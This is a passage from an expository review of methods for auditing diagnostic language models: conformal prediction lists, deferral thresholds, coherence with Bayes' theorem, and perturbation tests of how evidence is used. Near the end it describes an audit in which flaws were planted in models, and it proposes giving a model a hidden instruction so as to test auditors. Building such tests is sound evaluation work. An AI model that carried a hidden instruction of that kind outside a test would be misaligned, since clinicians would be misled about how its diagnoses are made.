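A threshold may look safe on the audit cases partly by luck, especially if the auditor tried many thresholds and kept the best. Shen corrects for this by calculating an upper limit on the true error rate, which becomes more conservative as the number of thresholds to choose from increases. With 200 labelled questions per task, only 3 of 22 combinations of model and task qualified for an error rate of at most 20%, and none qualified for 10%. One of the three, Qwen2.5-14B on questions about common misconceptions, could answer only 43.6% of the questions, and 14.2% of those answers were wrong.

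When a model was allowed to choose when to defer, it answered too often. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, removed key facts from medical exam questions and added an option to abstain. Human annotators reviewed a sample and judged abstaining to be appropriate in about 78% of cases. The model abstained in only 13% of the cases where they thought it should, although it was usually right to abstain when it did.

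When facts are missing, the right step may be to ask the patient for more information rather than hand the case to a clinician. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) treats these as separate actions. A rule based on one score can't choose between them, because a low score can mean either that the evidence is incomplete or that the model lacks knowledge of the disease.

### Building a list that contains the right diagnosis

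Conformal prediction returns a set of diagnoses instead of a single one. The auditor chooses an acceptable error rate α and collects *n* cases with known diagnoses, called the calibration set. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Give the correct diagnosis in each calibration case a score that is high when the model found it unlikely. For example, use 1 minus its share of 20 repeated answers.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
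3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 199 cases and an error target of 10%, the position is 200 × 0.9 = 180, so the threshold is the 180th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the list for a new patient includes every diagnosis that the model gives in at least 4 of 20 runs. The earlier patient had 12 answers for pulmonary embolism, 5 for pneumonia and 3 for a heart attack, so the list would contain pulmonary embolism and pneumonia. A threshold of 0.85 would add the heart attack.

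The guarantee is

P(the list contains the correct diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof is a simple argument about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 199, the score of that patient's correct diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The list contains the diagnosis if the rank is 180 or lower, which has a probability of 180/200, or 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. The proof holds even if the model is inaccurate or its scores are uncalibrated, though a poor model will produce long lists.

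Many versions of conformal prediction use token probabilities as scores, so they can't be used with many current proprietary models. In *API Is Enough*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) developed a version that needs only the model's text output. They calculate that estimating an answer's probability to within one percentage point would take 9,604 runs, but conformal prediction needs only a useful ranking, so about 30 runs can be enough.

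Many answers tie when the score is a simple count. Su and colleagues therefore also use the entropy of all the answers and each answer's similarity in meaning to the most common one. On trivia questions with a 25% error target, their lists for Llama-2-13B contained the right answer 75.3% of the time and had 1.43 entries on average. Lists from the best method using token probabilities averaged 1.55 entries.

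In open-ended diagnosis, the model may never name the right disease. When this happens, Su and colleagues give the correct answer an infinite score. If it happens in 20 or more of 199 calibration cases, the 180th smallest score is infinite, and the auditor cannot guarantee that a list built from the model's own answers will include the right disease 90% of the time. The auditor must then accept a higher error rate or find a better model.

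### Results on medical tasks

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested a text-only version on exam questions from six common specialties, using 20 answers per question from each of three open models. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o whether patients with acute kidney failure would die in hospital, based on notes from their first 24 hours in intensive care. This study adapted Su and colleagues' method but added token probabilities, which GPT-4o provides. Both studies aimed for lists that contained the right answer 90% of the time.

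| Model | Lists containing the right answer | Range across subgroups | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 83.3–89.7% (specialties) | 1.08 of 4 options |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 91.0–96.5% (specialties) | 1.18 of 4 options |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 86.2–92.4% (specialties) | 1.40 of 4 options |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 81.1–99.7% (survivors, deaths) | 1.67 of 2 outcomes |

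Llama missed the target in every specialty. Testoni and Calixto attribute this to overconfidence and to a calibration that carried over poorly to the test questions. Some of the differences between specialties could be due to chance, since no specialty had more than 145 questions.

The result for GPT-4o looks good overall, but the lists contained the true outcome for only 81.1% of patients who survived, compared with nearly all of those who died. The guarantee is an average over all patients, so a method can meet it while failing one group badly. An auditor can set a separate threshold for each group, but each threshold is then based on fewer cases.

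The study also shows why future patients must resemble the calibration cases. In the original group, 19.3% of patients had died, but Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues removed survivors until half of the remaining patients had died. At the original death rate, the same two figures would average about 85%, below the target.

About 67% of GPT-4o's lists contained both "death" and "survival". Such a list always includes the actual outcome but gives the doctor no information. In a differential diagnosis, a long list could also prompt unnecessary tests. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal lists for images of cervical cells with several experts' labels. The lists reliably included the true class but often added classes that the experts considered unlikely. An auditor should therefore report the length of the lists alongside the share that contain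 the right diagnosis.

### When experts disagree about the diagnosis

All these methods treat the reference diagnosis as correct. When no definitive test exists, the reference is often a majority vote of experts. If two dermatologists diagnose eczema and one diagnoses psoriasis, the reference diagnosis is eczema and the disagreement is not recorded.

In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on a classifier that chose among 419 skin conditions. They calibrated its lists of possible conditions on majority votes, with a coverage target of 73%. When they counted all the experts' opinions, weighted by how highly each expert had ranked each condition, the lists covered only 62%. One list left out melanoma even though experts had included it.

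Their solution is to draw the reference diagnosis at random in proportion to the experts' opinions. In the eczema example, each draw would give eczema with probability two thirds and psoriasis with probability one third. With ten draws per case, the lists reached the 73% target on average, but their average length rose from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions. Using several draws also weakens the formal guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, here from 73% to 46%, although the measured results stayed near the target.

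The longer lists more accurately reflect what the experts knew, but testing a model against them still measures agreement with dermatologists. If a biopsy or later follow-up can settle the diagnosis, an auditor should use that instead.

### How many cases an audit needs

An audit may find no harmful errors even if the model sometimes makes them. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper 95% confidence limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. Finding no harmful errors in 300 cases is compatible with a rate of about 1%, or 1,000 harmed patients among 100,000. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a harmful error.

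These numbers apply to the answers the hospital will use. If a deferral rule withholds 45% of answers, the auditor needs about 545 cases to be left with 300. To make a separate claim about children or pregnant women, the auditor needs 300 remaining cases from that group.

Recalibration has a similar problem. If 40 of 50 answers with a given score are right, the true accuracy at that score could plausibly be from 67% to 89%.

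Conformal prediction's guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, but it is an average over many possible calibration sets, whereas a hospital will usually calibrate once. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) make this point in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* and test it on images of colon tissue with a 90% target. With only 10 calibration cases, 19% of the calibrations produced lists that contained the right answer less than 85% of the time. With 200 cases, this shortfall disappeared. In the earlier example with 199 cases, the lists would usually contain the right answer between about 85% and 94% of the time in the long run.

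Only independent cases count towards these totals, so 20 runs of one case count as one. The second set used by Sinhal and colleagues had 7,180 images from just 25 slides. When they allowed for images sharing a slide, they could no longer be sure that agreement between prompts worked better than stated confidence on that set.

### When the developer changes the model

An audit result applies only to the model version, prompt and settings that were tested. Suppose a developer updates the model so that its repeated answers nearly always agree, even when they are wrong. With the old threshold, most conformal lists would shrink to one diagnosis and miss the right one more often. The shorter lists would look more decisive to the clinician, who would get no warning that the error rate had risen.

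A hosted model's behavior can change substantially within months. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version responded less to a request to reason step by step. The task wasn't medical, but an auditor who had validated the same prompt in March would have found it much less accurate in June.

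A model's confidence can change between versions as much as its accuracy. GPT-5 was much better calibrated than GPT-4o on the ultrasound cases, so a correction fitted to GPT-4o would lower GPT-5's confidence far too much.

Some developers let customers pin a version. OpenAI, for example, has offered dated snapshots through its API, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, so a hospital can keep using the version it tested. Pinning only delays the problem, because developers eventually retire old snapshots. It also doesn't stop the hidden instructions or search tools in a finished product from changing, and people who use a consumer app generally can't choose a snapshot. Even researchers may not know which version they are testing. Sinhal and colleagues compared MedGemma with Gemma-3 through a hosted service that didn't identify the exact version of either model, so they couldn't attribute the difference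 between the two to medical training alone.

A hospital can watch for changes in the model by rerunning a fixed set of cases on a schedule and comparing the answers, scores and list lengths with those from the original audit. This needs only text access and complements any monitoring that regulators require. A small set will reveal only large changes, since a fall from 90 to 85 correct answers in 100 cases could be due to chance. After a known change of version, the hospital needs to repeat the calibration, preferably on recent patients whose cases the new model can't have seen in training.

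## Do the model's probability estimates follow Bayes' theorem?

A coherence test compares a model's probability estimates with one another, so it doesn't require cases with known diagnoses, whereas an auditor needs many such cases to turn a confidence score into an error rate. The test requires only text access to the model. If the estimates are inconsistent, at least one of them must be wrong.

The auditor asks the model for the probability of a disease before a test, the test's sensitivity and specificity in such patients, and the probability of the disease after a positive result. The auditor then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the posttest probability from the first three answers and compares it with the model's fourth answer.

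Suppose a model accepts the figures from the earlier example, a pretest probability of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 4.5, but puts the posttest probability at 80% instead of 33%. Log-odds, the logit scale used in Platt scaling, are convenient for measuring the error because they turn Bayes' theorem into a sum:

posttest log-odds = pretest log-odds + ln(likelihood ratio).

The correct log-odds are −2.197 + 1.504 = −0.693, but the model's answer of 80% has log-odds of 1.386. The difference is about 2.1, so the model's odds are eight times too high. For a rare disease, the same error would turn a correct 1% into 7.5%, which looks much smaller in percentage points.

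This check doesn't show which estimate is wrong. A posttest probability of 80% would be right if the likelihood ratio were 36, or if the pretest probability were 47%. An auditor can compare the accuracy figures with published studies of the diagnostic test, and the pretest probability with local records.

### Other checks

Probabilities for mutually exclusive diagnoses should add up to 100%, as long as the list includes an option for "something else". This check doesn't apply to diseases that a patient can have together, such as pneumonia and a pulmonary embolism.

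A finding and its absence should move the estimate in opposite directions. The exact rule is the law of total probability:

P(disease) = P(disease | positive) × P(positive) + P(disease | negative) × P(negative).

In the example, 27% of patients test positive. The average of the probabilities after a positive and a negative result, weighted by how often each result occurs, equals the original 10% (0.27 × 33.3% + 0.73 × 1.4%). A model whose estimate after a positive result is 80% can't satisfy this rule, whatever its estimate after a negative one, because 0.27 × 80% is 21.6%, which is already more than 10%.

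The order of the findings shouldn't change the model's final estimate, unless the order carries medical information, such as which symptom started first. An auditor can test this by presenting the same findings in several orders and comparing the final estimates.

The order of the questions can also affect a model's estimates. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor before and after being told that one of the two had recently performed surgery. They also estimated the shares of doctors and of nurses who perform surgery. When Claude estimated these shares first, it gave a 100% probability every time that the person who had operated was the doctor. When it estimated them last, its median answer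 was 95%.

In nearly every run, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the coherent answer is 100%, and an answer of 95% is infinitely far from it in log-odds. An auditor has to decide in advance how to treat estimates of 0% and 100%. One option is to replace them with 0.1% and 99.9%.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) distinguishes between asking for all the probabilities in one chat and asking for each in a separate chat. In one chat, a model can calculate later answers from earlier ones, so consistent estimates may show only that it can do the arithmetic. Asking in separate chats is a harder test of consistency.

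Some incoherence is random, because a model may give the same event a 30% probability in one run and 40% in the next. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that repeated estimates of the same event varied most in the middle of the scale and least near 0% and 100%, as people's estimates do. The paper also found systematic violations of the rules of probability, similar to those in human judgments. Averaging many runs removes the random variation but not these systematic errors.

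### GPT-4, o1-preview and 553 clinicians

Other researchers have compared models' estimates with reference values from the medical literature. In October 2023, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-4 each of five short cases 100 times (*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, 2023). In a national survey in 2018 and 2019, 553 clinicians had answered the same cases. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues repeated the experiment with o1-preview, an early reasoning model (*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, 2024). The table gives the median estimates before the test and after a positive result for the four clinical cases.

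| Case | Reference | Clinicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% → 46–65% | 80% → 95% | 72% → 95% | 70% → 94.9% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% → 3–9% | 5% → 50% | 1.4% → 7.8% | 0.3% → 2.8% |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 1–4.4% → 2–11% | 10% → 70% | 2.5% → 68.7% | 5% → 10.9% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% → 0–8.3% | 20% → 80% | 25.6% → 90% | 15% → 90% |

Before any test, GPT-4 estimated the probability of pneumonia at 72% and clinicians estimated it at 80%, both far above the reference range. GPT-4 also overestimated how informative the test was. Its estimates imply a likelihood ratio of about 7.4 for a positive result, compared with about 2.6 from the reference values. After a negative result, its estimate fell to 25%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 0.13, compared with about 0.33 from the reference values. These figures are approximate because they come from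 medians.

The error was much larger for cardiac ischaemia. GPT-4's estimates implied a likelihood ratio of about 86 for a positive stress test, whereas the reference values imply a ratio between 2 and 3. Estimates from the newer o1-preview implied a ratio of 2.3, but its estimates for pneumonia did not improve in the same way.

In the urinary case, the patient had bacteria in the urine but no symptoms, although the question called it a urinary tract infection. Some clinicians noticed the discrepancy. Rodman and colleagues think GPT-4 accepted the label. If so, its 90% estimate resulted more from relying on the label than from miscalculating.

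The fifth case was a plain statistics question whose correct answer was 2%. GPT-4 answered 2%, while the clinicians' median answer was 95%. GPT-4 could therefore apply Bayes' theorem when the question called for a calculation, and its errors on the clinical cases probably came from the figures it supplied itself.

GPT-4's average error was smaller than the clinicians' before testing and after a negative result. This was true even in the urinary case, where the clinicians' median estimate of 20% was closer to the truth than GPT-4's 26%, because the clinicians' estimates varied so widely that their average error was 32 percentage points, compared with 26 for GPT-4. After a positive result, GPT-4 was more accurate than the clinicians in two cases, about as accurate in two and less accurate in the urinary case.

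Clinicians are a weak standard for this task. Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015), in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, reviewed 24 studies. In the 13 that reported the share of participants who correctly calculated the posttest probability from the figures they were given, it ranged from 0% to 61%. Most participants overestimated the probability of disease after a positive result. In one study, 56% of participants thought a negative result made the disease more likely, getting even the direction of the change wrong. In five studies, clinicians did better when researchers gave them counts of patients, such as "8 of the 10 women with breast cancer", instead of percentages.

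A model that learns from text written by people who overrate positive test results may learn to overrate them too. GPT-4's estimates after a positive result were almost identical to the clinicians' for pneumonia and cardiac ischaemia, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Coherence in newer models

Larger models seem to update their probabilities more coherently. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured the correlation between the updates that open models made and those that Bayes' theorem required. Across five model families, the correlation rose with model size and with scores on standard benchmarks. However, correlation doesn't reveal consistent exaggeration, because a model that made every update twice as large as it should be would still have a correlation of 1.

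In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' diagnostic probabilities obey the law of total probability. They tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. Each model estimated the probability of a condition with one patient characteristic withheld, then estimated how likely each value of that characteristic was and how probable the condition would be given each value. The gap between the first estimate and the one implied by the others was typically much larger than for a conventional statistical model fitted to the true probabilities. No language model was consistently the most coherent, not even GPT-5 at high reasoning effort.

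*Latent Coherence* (October 2026) tested the same law on seven frontier models and found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold between them. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular questions and unrelated to how long the model reasoned. It was a sign that the model's estimate was wrong. If this holds for clinical cases, an auditor could use incoherence to choose which answers to review first, before anyone knows the diagnoses.

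### How far should a new fact shift the diagnosis?

Script concordance tests measure how people revise a diagnosis without asking them for a probability. Test-takers read a short case and a hypothesis, then a new fact, and rate how the fact changes the likelihood of the hypothesis, often on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). For example, they might rate how a swollen leg changes the likelihood that a breathless patient has a pulmonary embolism. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) explain in *Script Concordance Tests* that the format is meant for ambiguous situations and that the score reflects agreement with a panel of experts.

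The usual scoring method gives partial credit. If six of ten experts choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2, an answer of +1 earns a full point, 0 earns half a point and +2 earns a sixth of a point. Any other answer earns nothing.

McCoy and colleagues published a benchmark of 750 such questions in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They compared ten language models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, while GPT-4o scored 63.9%, DeepSeek-R1 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. The reasoning models matched or exceeded the students on several of the exams but did not match senior residents or attending physicians.

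The models tuned for reasoning chose extreme ratings too often and failed to identify when a new fact should change nothing. PcMED Project suggests that training a model to explain its thinking step by step may make it less flexible. The preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* gives some support for this, since o1-preview scored 58.5% and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 63.6%. But o3, also a reasoning model, came first in the final study.

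A model can score low without violating Bayes' theorem. The scale doesn't define how large a likelihood ratio must be for a rating of +2, so a model could agree with the experts about the strength of the evidence and still give more extreme ratings. The experts may also be wrong, since clinicians often overrate positive results. The rating of 0 is less ambiguous because it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1. A model that rates a diagnosis as more or less likely after an irrelevant fact is therefore making a mistake, regardless of how it uses the rest of the scale.

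### Inferring the model's assumptions from its choices

Auditors can also avoid asking for probabilities by changing the stated setting and checking whether the diagnoses change. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 322 cases from a radiology journal's quiz. The model named three possible diagnoses per case, and these included the correct one 64.9% of the time. The figure rose to 70.2% when they told the model that this was a quiz and that rare diseases were more likely, and fell to 59.9% when they presented the patients as visitors to a primary care clinic.

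Both changes are in the direction that Bayes' theorem predicts. The drop in accuracy isn't evidence of poor reasoning, because the prompt falsely placed the cases in primary care, where common diseases are more likely. But the quiz prompt told Claude almost directly to favour rare diseases, so the improvement may show only that Claude follows instructions. Without explicit probabilities, nobody can tell whether the changes were the right size.

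Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues (2026) developed a method for getting numbers from a model that never states any, described in *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations*. They described three imaginary patients to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and asked whether patient 3 was more similar to patient 1 or patient 2. All three had a value for one measurement, such as the amount of air they could blow out in a second. Only patient 3 had a value for another, such as total lung capacity. If the model treats the two measurements as related, the extra value should sometimes change its answer.

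The researchers varied patient 3's values and fitted a curve to the choices:

logit P(model chooses patient 2) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (shared measurement) + *b*₂ × (extra measurement).

The ratio *b*₂/*b*₁ measures how much the extra measurement counts relative to the shared one. The team then swapped the roles of the two measurements and multiplied the two ratios, which gives approximately the square of the correlation. For example, ratios of 0.5 and 0.8 would give a product of 0.40 and a correlation of about 0.63.

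Most of the correlations for lung disease were medically plausible. When Kabus and colleagues instead asked the model directly for each correlation 50 times, the answers typically had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3. For air pollution and lung capacity, the answers formed two groups, one positive and one negative. The comparison method gave narrower ranges, partly because each estimate pools more than a thousand answers. Averaging the 50 direct answers would also have given a much narrower range, but an average of positive and negative answers would mean little.

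Some of the inferred correlations contradict each other. The amount of air blown out in one second had a correlation of 0.69 with that amount's share of the full breath, and of 0.55 with total lung capacity. Given those two values, the correlation between the share and the capacity cannot be below −0.22, but the method gave −0.55. The model may use different assumptions for different pairs, or the formula may distort the estimates. Avoiding direct questions about numbers therefore doesn't guarantee consistent estimates. However, the method needs only text, so an auditor could use it on a proprietary model.

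### Does the stated probability affect the diagnosis?

Estimates can be coherent and still be wrong. A model that started at a 72% probability of pneumonia and applied the reference likelihood ratio of 2.6 would arrive at 87%. It would pass the coherence test, even though 87% is above the reference range of 46% to 65% after a positive result.

Incoherent estimates can still rank patients correctly. Suppose three patients have true posttest probabilities of 10%, 33% and 60%, and a model overestimates each patient's odds by a factor of eight. Its estimates would be 47%, 80% and 92%, which are in the right order. As with model B, such estimates could lead to unnecessary treatment, but recalibration can correct them because the odds are off by the same factor for every patient.

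A more basic objection is that the model may produce a number only because someone asked for it, and the number may be unrelated to how it diagnoses. Yamin and colleagues tested this by asking for the probability in one conversation and a decision in another. In the second, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

If the stated probability captured all the information the model used, its decisions would add no information about who had the disease. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% probability of disease. If the patients it diagnoses have the disease more often than the rest of the group, its decisions must have used information that the 30% left out. Yamin and colleagues found such extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task, and recalibrating the probabilities didn't remove it.

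The gap was small for the strongest models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by an average of 5% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, compared with 15% for Llama 4. The decisions also generally changed with the probabilities, and the only clear violation was by Llama 4 on the fever task. So the stated probabilities were not arbitrary, at least for GPT-5 on simplified cases.

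Even a perfect match would show only that the model behaves as if it used the stated probability. It wouldn't prove that the probability affects the decision, because the same facts in the case could produce both. An auditor who has cases with known diagnoses can run this test using only text.

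## Which findings in a case change the diagnosis?

A perturbation test changes one part of a case and checks whether the effect on the diagnosis is medically correct. This shows which facts the answer depends on. The test doesn't require a stated probability, so it works on models that only name diseases.

An auditor can delete a finding, reverse it or alter its value, and each edit should have a different effect. In the earlier example, a positive test raised the probability of disease from 10% to 33%. Deleting the result should return the probability to 10%, while changing it to negative should lower it to 1.4%. Deleting "no chest pain" from a note likewise leaves it unknown whether the patient has chest pain. Some deletions should change nothing, either because the finding is irrelevant or because the remaining evidence is strong enough to support the same diagnosis. The auditor therefore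 needs to write down the expected change before running the edited case.

### Measuring how findings combine

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) developed a systematic version of this test in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*. They split each case into evidence units, such as a symptom, an item of medical history or a statement that a symptom is absent. They showed a model different subsets of these units, each time with the same lettered list of candidate diagnoses, and recorded the probability of each letter.

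For each subset *T*, they calculated a margin, which measures how strongly the model prefers a diagnosis to its closest rival:

*v*(*T*) = ln P(diagnosis) − ln P(strongest rival).

A positive margin means that the model would choose the diagnosis. The interaction of a set of findings *S* is the part of the margin that comes from their combination, beyond what the individual findings and smaller combinations contribute:

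*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)<sup>|*S*| − |*T*|</sup> *v*(*T*),

where the sum covers every subset *T* of *S*, including the empty one. For two findings, this is the margin with both, minus the margin with each one alone, plus the margin with neither. Suppose a model gives these margins for asthma:

| Findings shown | Margin for asthma |
|---|---|
| Neither | −1.0 |
| Wheeze | 1.0 |
| No recent travel | −1.0 |
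| Wheeze and no recent travel | 2.5 |

Wheeze alone raises the margin by 2.0, as it should, and "no recent travel" alone has no effect. The interaction is 2.5 − 1.0 − (−1.0) + (−1.0) = 1.5, so the combination multiplies the odds of asthma over its closest rival by a further 4.5, for no medical reason. An auditor who looked only at the chosen diagnosis would miss this, because the model picks asthma whenever the case includes wheeze.

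Many large interactions are legitimate. For example, two signs of the same disease may overlap, so the second adds less than it would alone. Similarly, evidence for pneumonia should lower the margin for asthma. A clinician has to judge whether each interaction makes sense for the diagnosis.

### Eleven invalid uses of evidence

Liao and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 8 billion weights on 500 cases from DDXPlus, a dataset of structured patient findings, and 400 cases from two collections of case reports. Most of the interactions looked plausible. On DDXPlus, support for the correct diagnosis and conflict between competing diagnoses accounted for 89% of total interaction strength.

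Five medical reviewers then judged 130 strong interactions from DDXPlus without knowing which model had produced them. They found 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. In some of the invalid interactions, "no recent travel" counted as evidence for asthma, allergic sinusitis or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. In others, details about a rash counted as evidence for a groin hernia or influenza. All 11 came from the 20 interactions that the researchers' rules had flagged as possible misuse of an absent finding. Because the sample deliberately included many suspicious interactions, 11 in 130 isn't an estimate of how often models misuse evidence.

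An analysis of one finding at a time detected none of the 11, because four were pairs and seven were triples. In the asthma example, adding "no recent travel" to an empty case changes nothing. Removing it from the full case lowers the margin from 2.5 to 1.0, but in cases with more findings, removal can also miss an interaction, because the resulting change is the sum of the finding's own effect and all its interactions with the other findings. If "no recent travel" also combined with fever to lower the asthma margin by 1.5, the two errors would cancel and removing it wouldn't change the margin. The reviewers saw only combinations of up to three findings, so the study doesn't show that three is enough.

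An invalid interaction may have little effect on the final diagnosis. The researchers deleted, blanked out or reversed the travel history in cases where it had seemed influential. The scores changed substantially in 11.6% of these tests, compared with 5.6% where it had seemed unimportant, and the rank of the correct diagnosis changed in only 0.7%.

Deleting a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, from one case had a much larger effect. It lowered BioMistral's margin for the disease by 6.13, which cut the odds by a factor of about 460 and changed the diagnosis. Family history is relevant but not nearly that informative, so the model was probably reacting to the disease's name in the text.

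Deleting text can also create misleading results. When Liao and colleagues replaced a finding with "not specified" instead of deleting it, the number of suspicious interactions per case fell from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral but only from 2.38 to 2.17 for Qwen. An auditor should try both edits and distrust any result that appears with only one.

### The cost of testing a closed model

The method uses token probabilities, which many proprietary models don't provide. An auditor can instead run each version of the case repeatedly and count the answers. If 14 of 20 answers are asthma and 4 are bronchitis, the margin is ln(14/4) = 1.25. For reasoning models, counts also capture the variation between runs.

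This method takes many calls to the model. A case with eight findings has one version with no findings, eight with a single finding, 28 with a pair and 56 with a triple, for a total of 93. At 20 answers per version, the auditor needs 1,860 calls per case. If each call used as many tokens as GPT-5 did in the ultrasound study, one case would take about 12 million tokens.

Even then, the estimates would be rough. The margin of 1.25 has a standard error of about 0.57. A pair's interaction combines four margins, which raises the standard error to about 1.1. The auditor therefore couldn't distinguish the 1.5 in the asthma example from chance. If all 20 answers agree, the auditor also can't tell from the counts how strong the model's preference is.

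The auditor can make fewer calls by having a clinician choose a few suspicious pairs of findings in advance. Each pair needs only four versions of the case, so collecting 100 answers per version takes 400 calls for each pair and reduces the standard error to about 0.5. But the auditor won't discover combinations that nobody suspected.

### An audit with planted flaws

Auditors usually can't tell how many flaws they have missed, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, avoided this problem by planting flaws themselves. They trained eight conventional models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability, and made 24 copies with one flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor,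 and others predicted a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a certain age. GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 models three times each. It could submit invented patients and see the predictions, but not the models' internals.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). All three misses were on the same model, the one with the smallest reversed effect. Runs on the same model always agreed, so the 72 runs amount to 24 results, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%.

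False alarms were much more common than Liu and Yang had expected. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these failures described something present in the model but too small to pass, such as minor steps in its predictions. But 15% of the 1,089 reports described problems that the program could not find in the model at all. On the eight models without planted flaws, 21 of 24 runs still listed at least one problem.

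The planted flaw was first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But the first item can't be trusted when nobody knows whether the model has a flaw, because in 11 of the 21 runs that reported problems in an unflawed model, the first problem listed was not found in the model.

A script written to find the flaws caught all 24, but the people who wrote it knew which three kinds to look for. GPT-6 Astra's prompt also listed these kinds, so the study doesn't show how well the model would find a kind of flaw it wasn't told to expect.

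The 96% detection rate probably doesn't carry over to audits of language models. The stroke models took 25 defined inputs and returned an exact number, which let the auditor test many invented patients at once. A diagnostic language model accepts any text and answers in words, and its answers vary between runs. Most of the planted flaws changed the log-odds by one unit, a change that would be hard to detect from 20 answers.

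An auditor could use the same design on a language model, for example by giving the model a hidden instruction to ignore kidney function and checking whether the audit finds the flaw. The false alarms are also a reason to use further queries to check every problem that an AI auditor reports.

### When the right option is missing

Another perturbation changes the answer options but leaves the patient's findings alone. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. A model that works out its answer from the case should choose the new option in those 68 questions.

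All six models did worse on the altered questions. The two reasoning models lost the least, with DeepSeek-R1's accuracy falling from 93% to 84% and o3-mini's from 96% to 79%. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 81% to 43%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 points.

Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. Kim and colleagues provoked similar errors with misleading questions. But the new option may also make the questions harder, because choosing it requires rejecting every alternative, and a model may have learned that exams usually list the right answer. No physicians took the altered test, so nobody knows how much of the drop is due to difficulty. The test does resemble a real situation in which a clinician asks a model to choose among three suspected diseases and the patient has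 a fourth.

Even the order of the answer options can matter. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), which mainly tests edits to a model's written reasoning, shuffling the options lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 27 to 45 points. This effect is surprisingly large and needs replication, since it comes from one small model, but shuffling the options is an easy precaution in any multiple-choice audit.

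### The order of information

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether the order of the findings affects the diagnosis. They used the records of 2,400 patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, or an inflamed gallbladder or colon, and gave three models based on Llama 2 the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging in every possible order. The data's terms of use prohibited sending the records to OpenAI or Google.

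For Llama 2 Chat, accuracy on pancreatitis varied by 18.0 points between the best and worst orders of information. The largest ranges for the other two models were 7.9 and 5.4 points. The best order depended on the disease, so a doctor would need to know the diagnosis to choose it. More information could also make the models less accurate. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis was 21.6 points higher when it was given only the laboratory results and the patient's history than when it was given everything.

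The order of information in a case still affects newer models. In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, Bateni and Abdolali (2026) tested three proprietary models on case descriptions of children with suspected appendicitis at two German hospitals, then swapped the two halves of each description. The table shows each model's accuracy and the share of children it diagnosed with appendicitis, before and after the swap.

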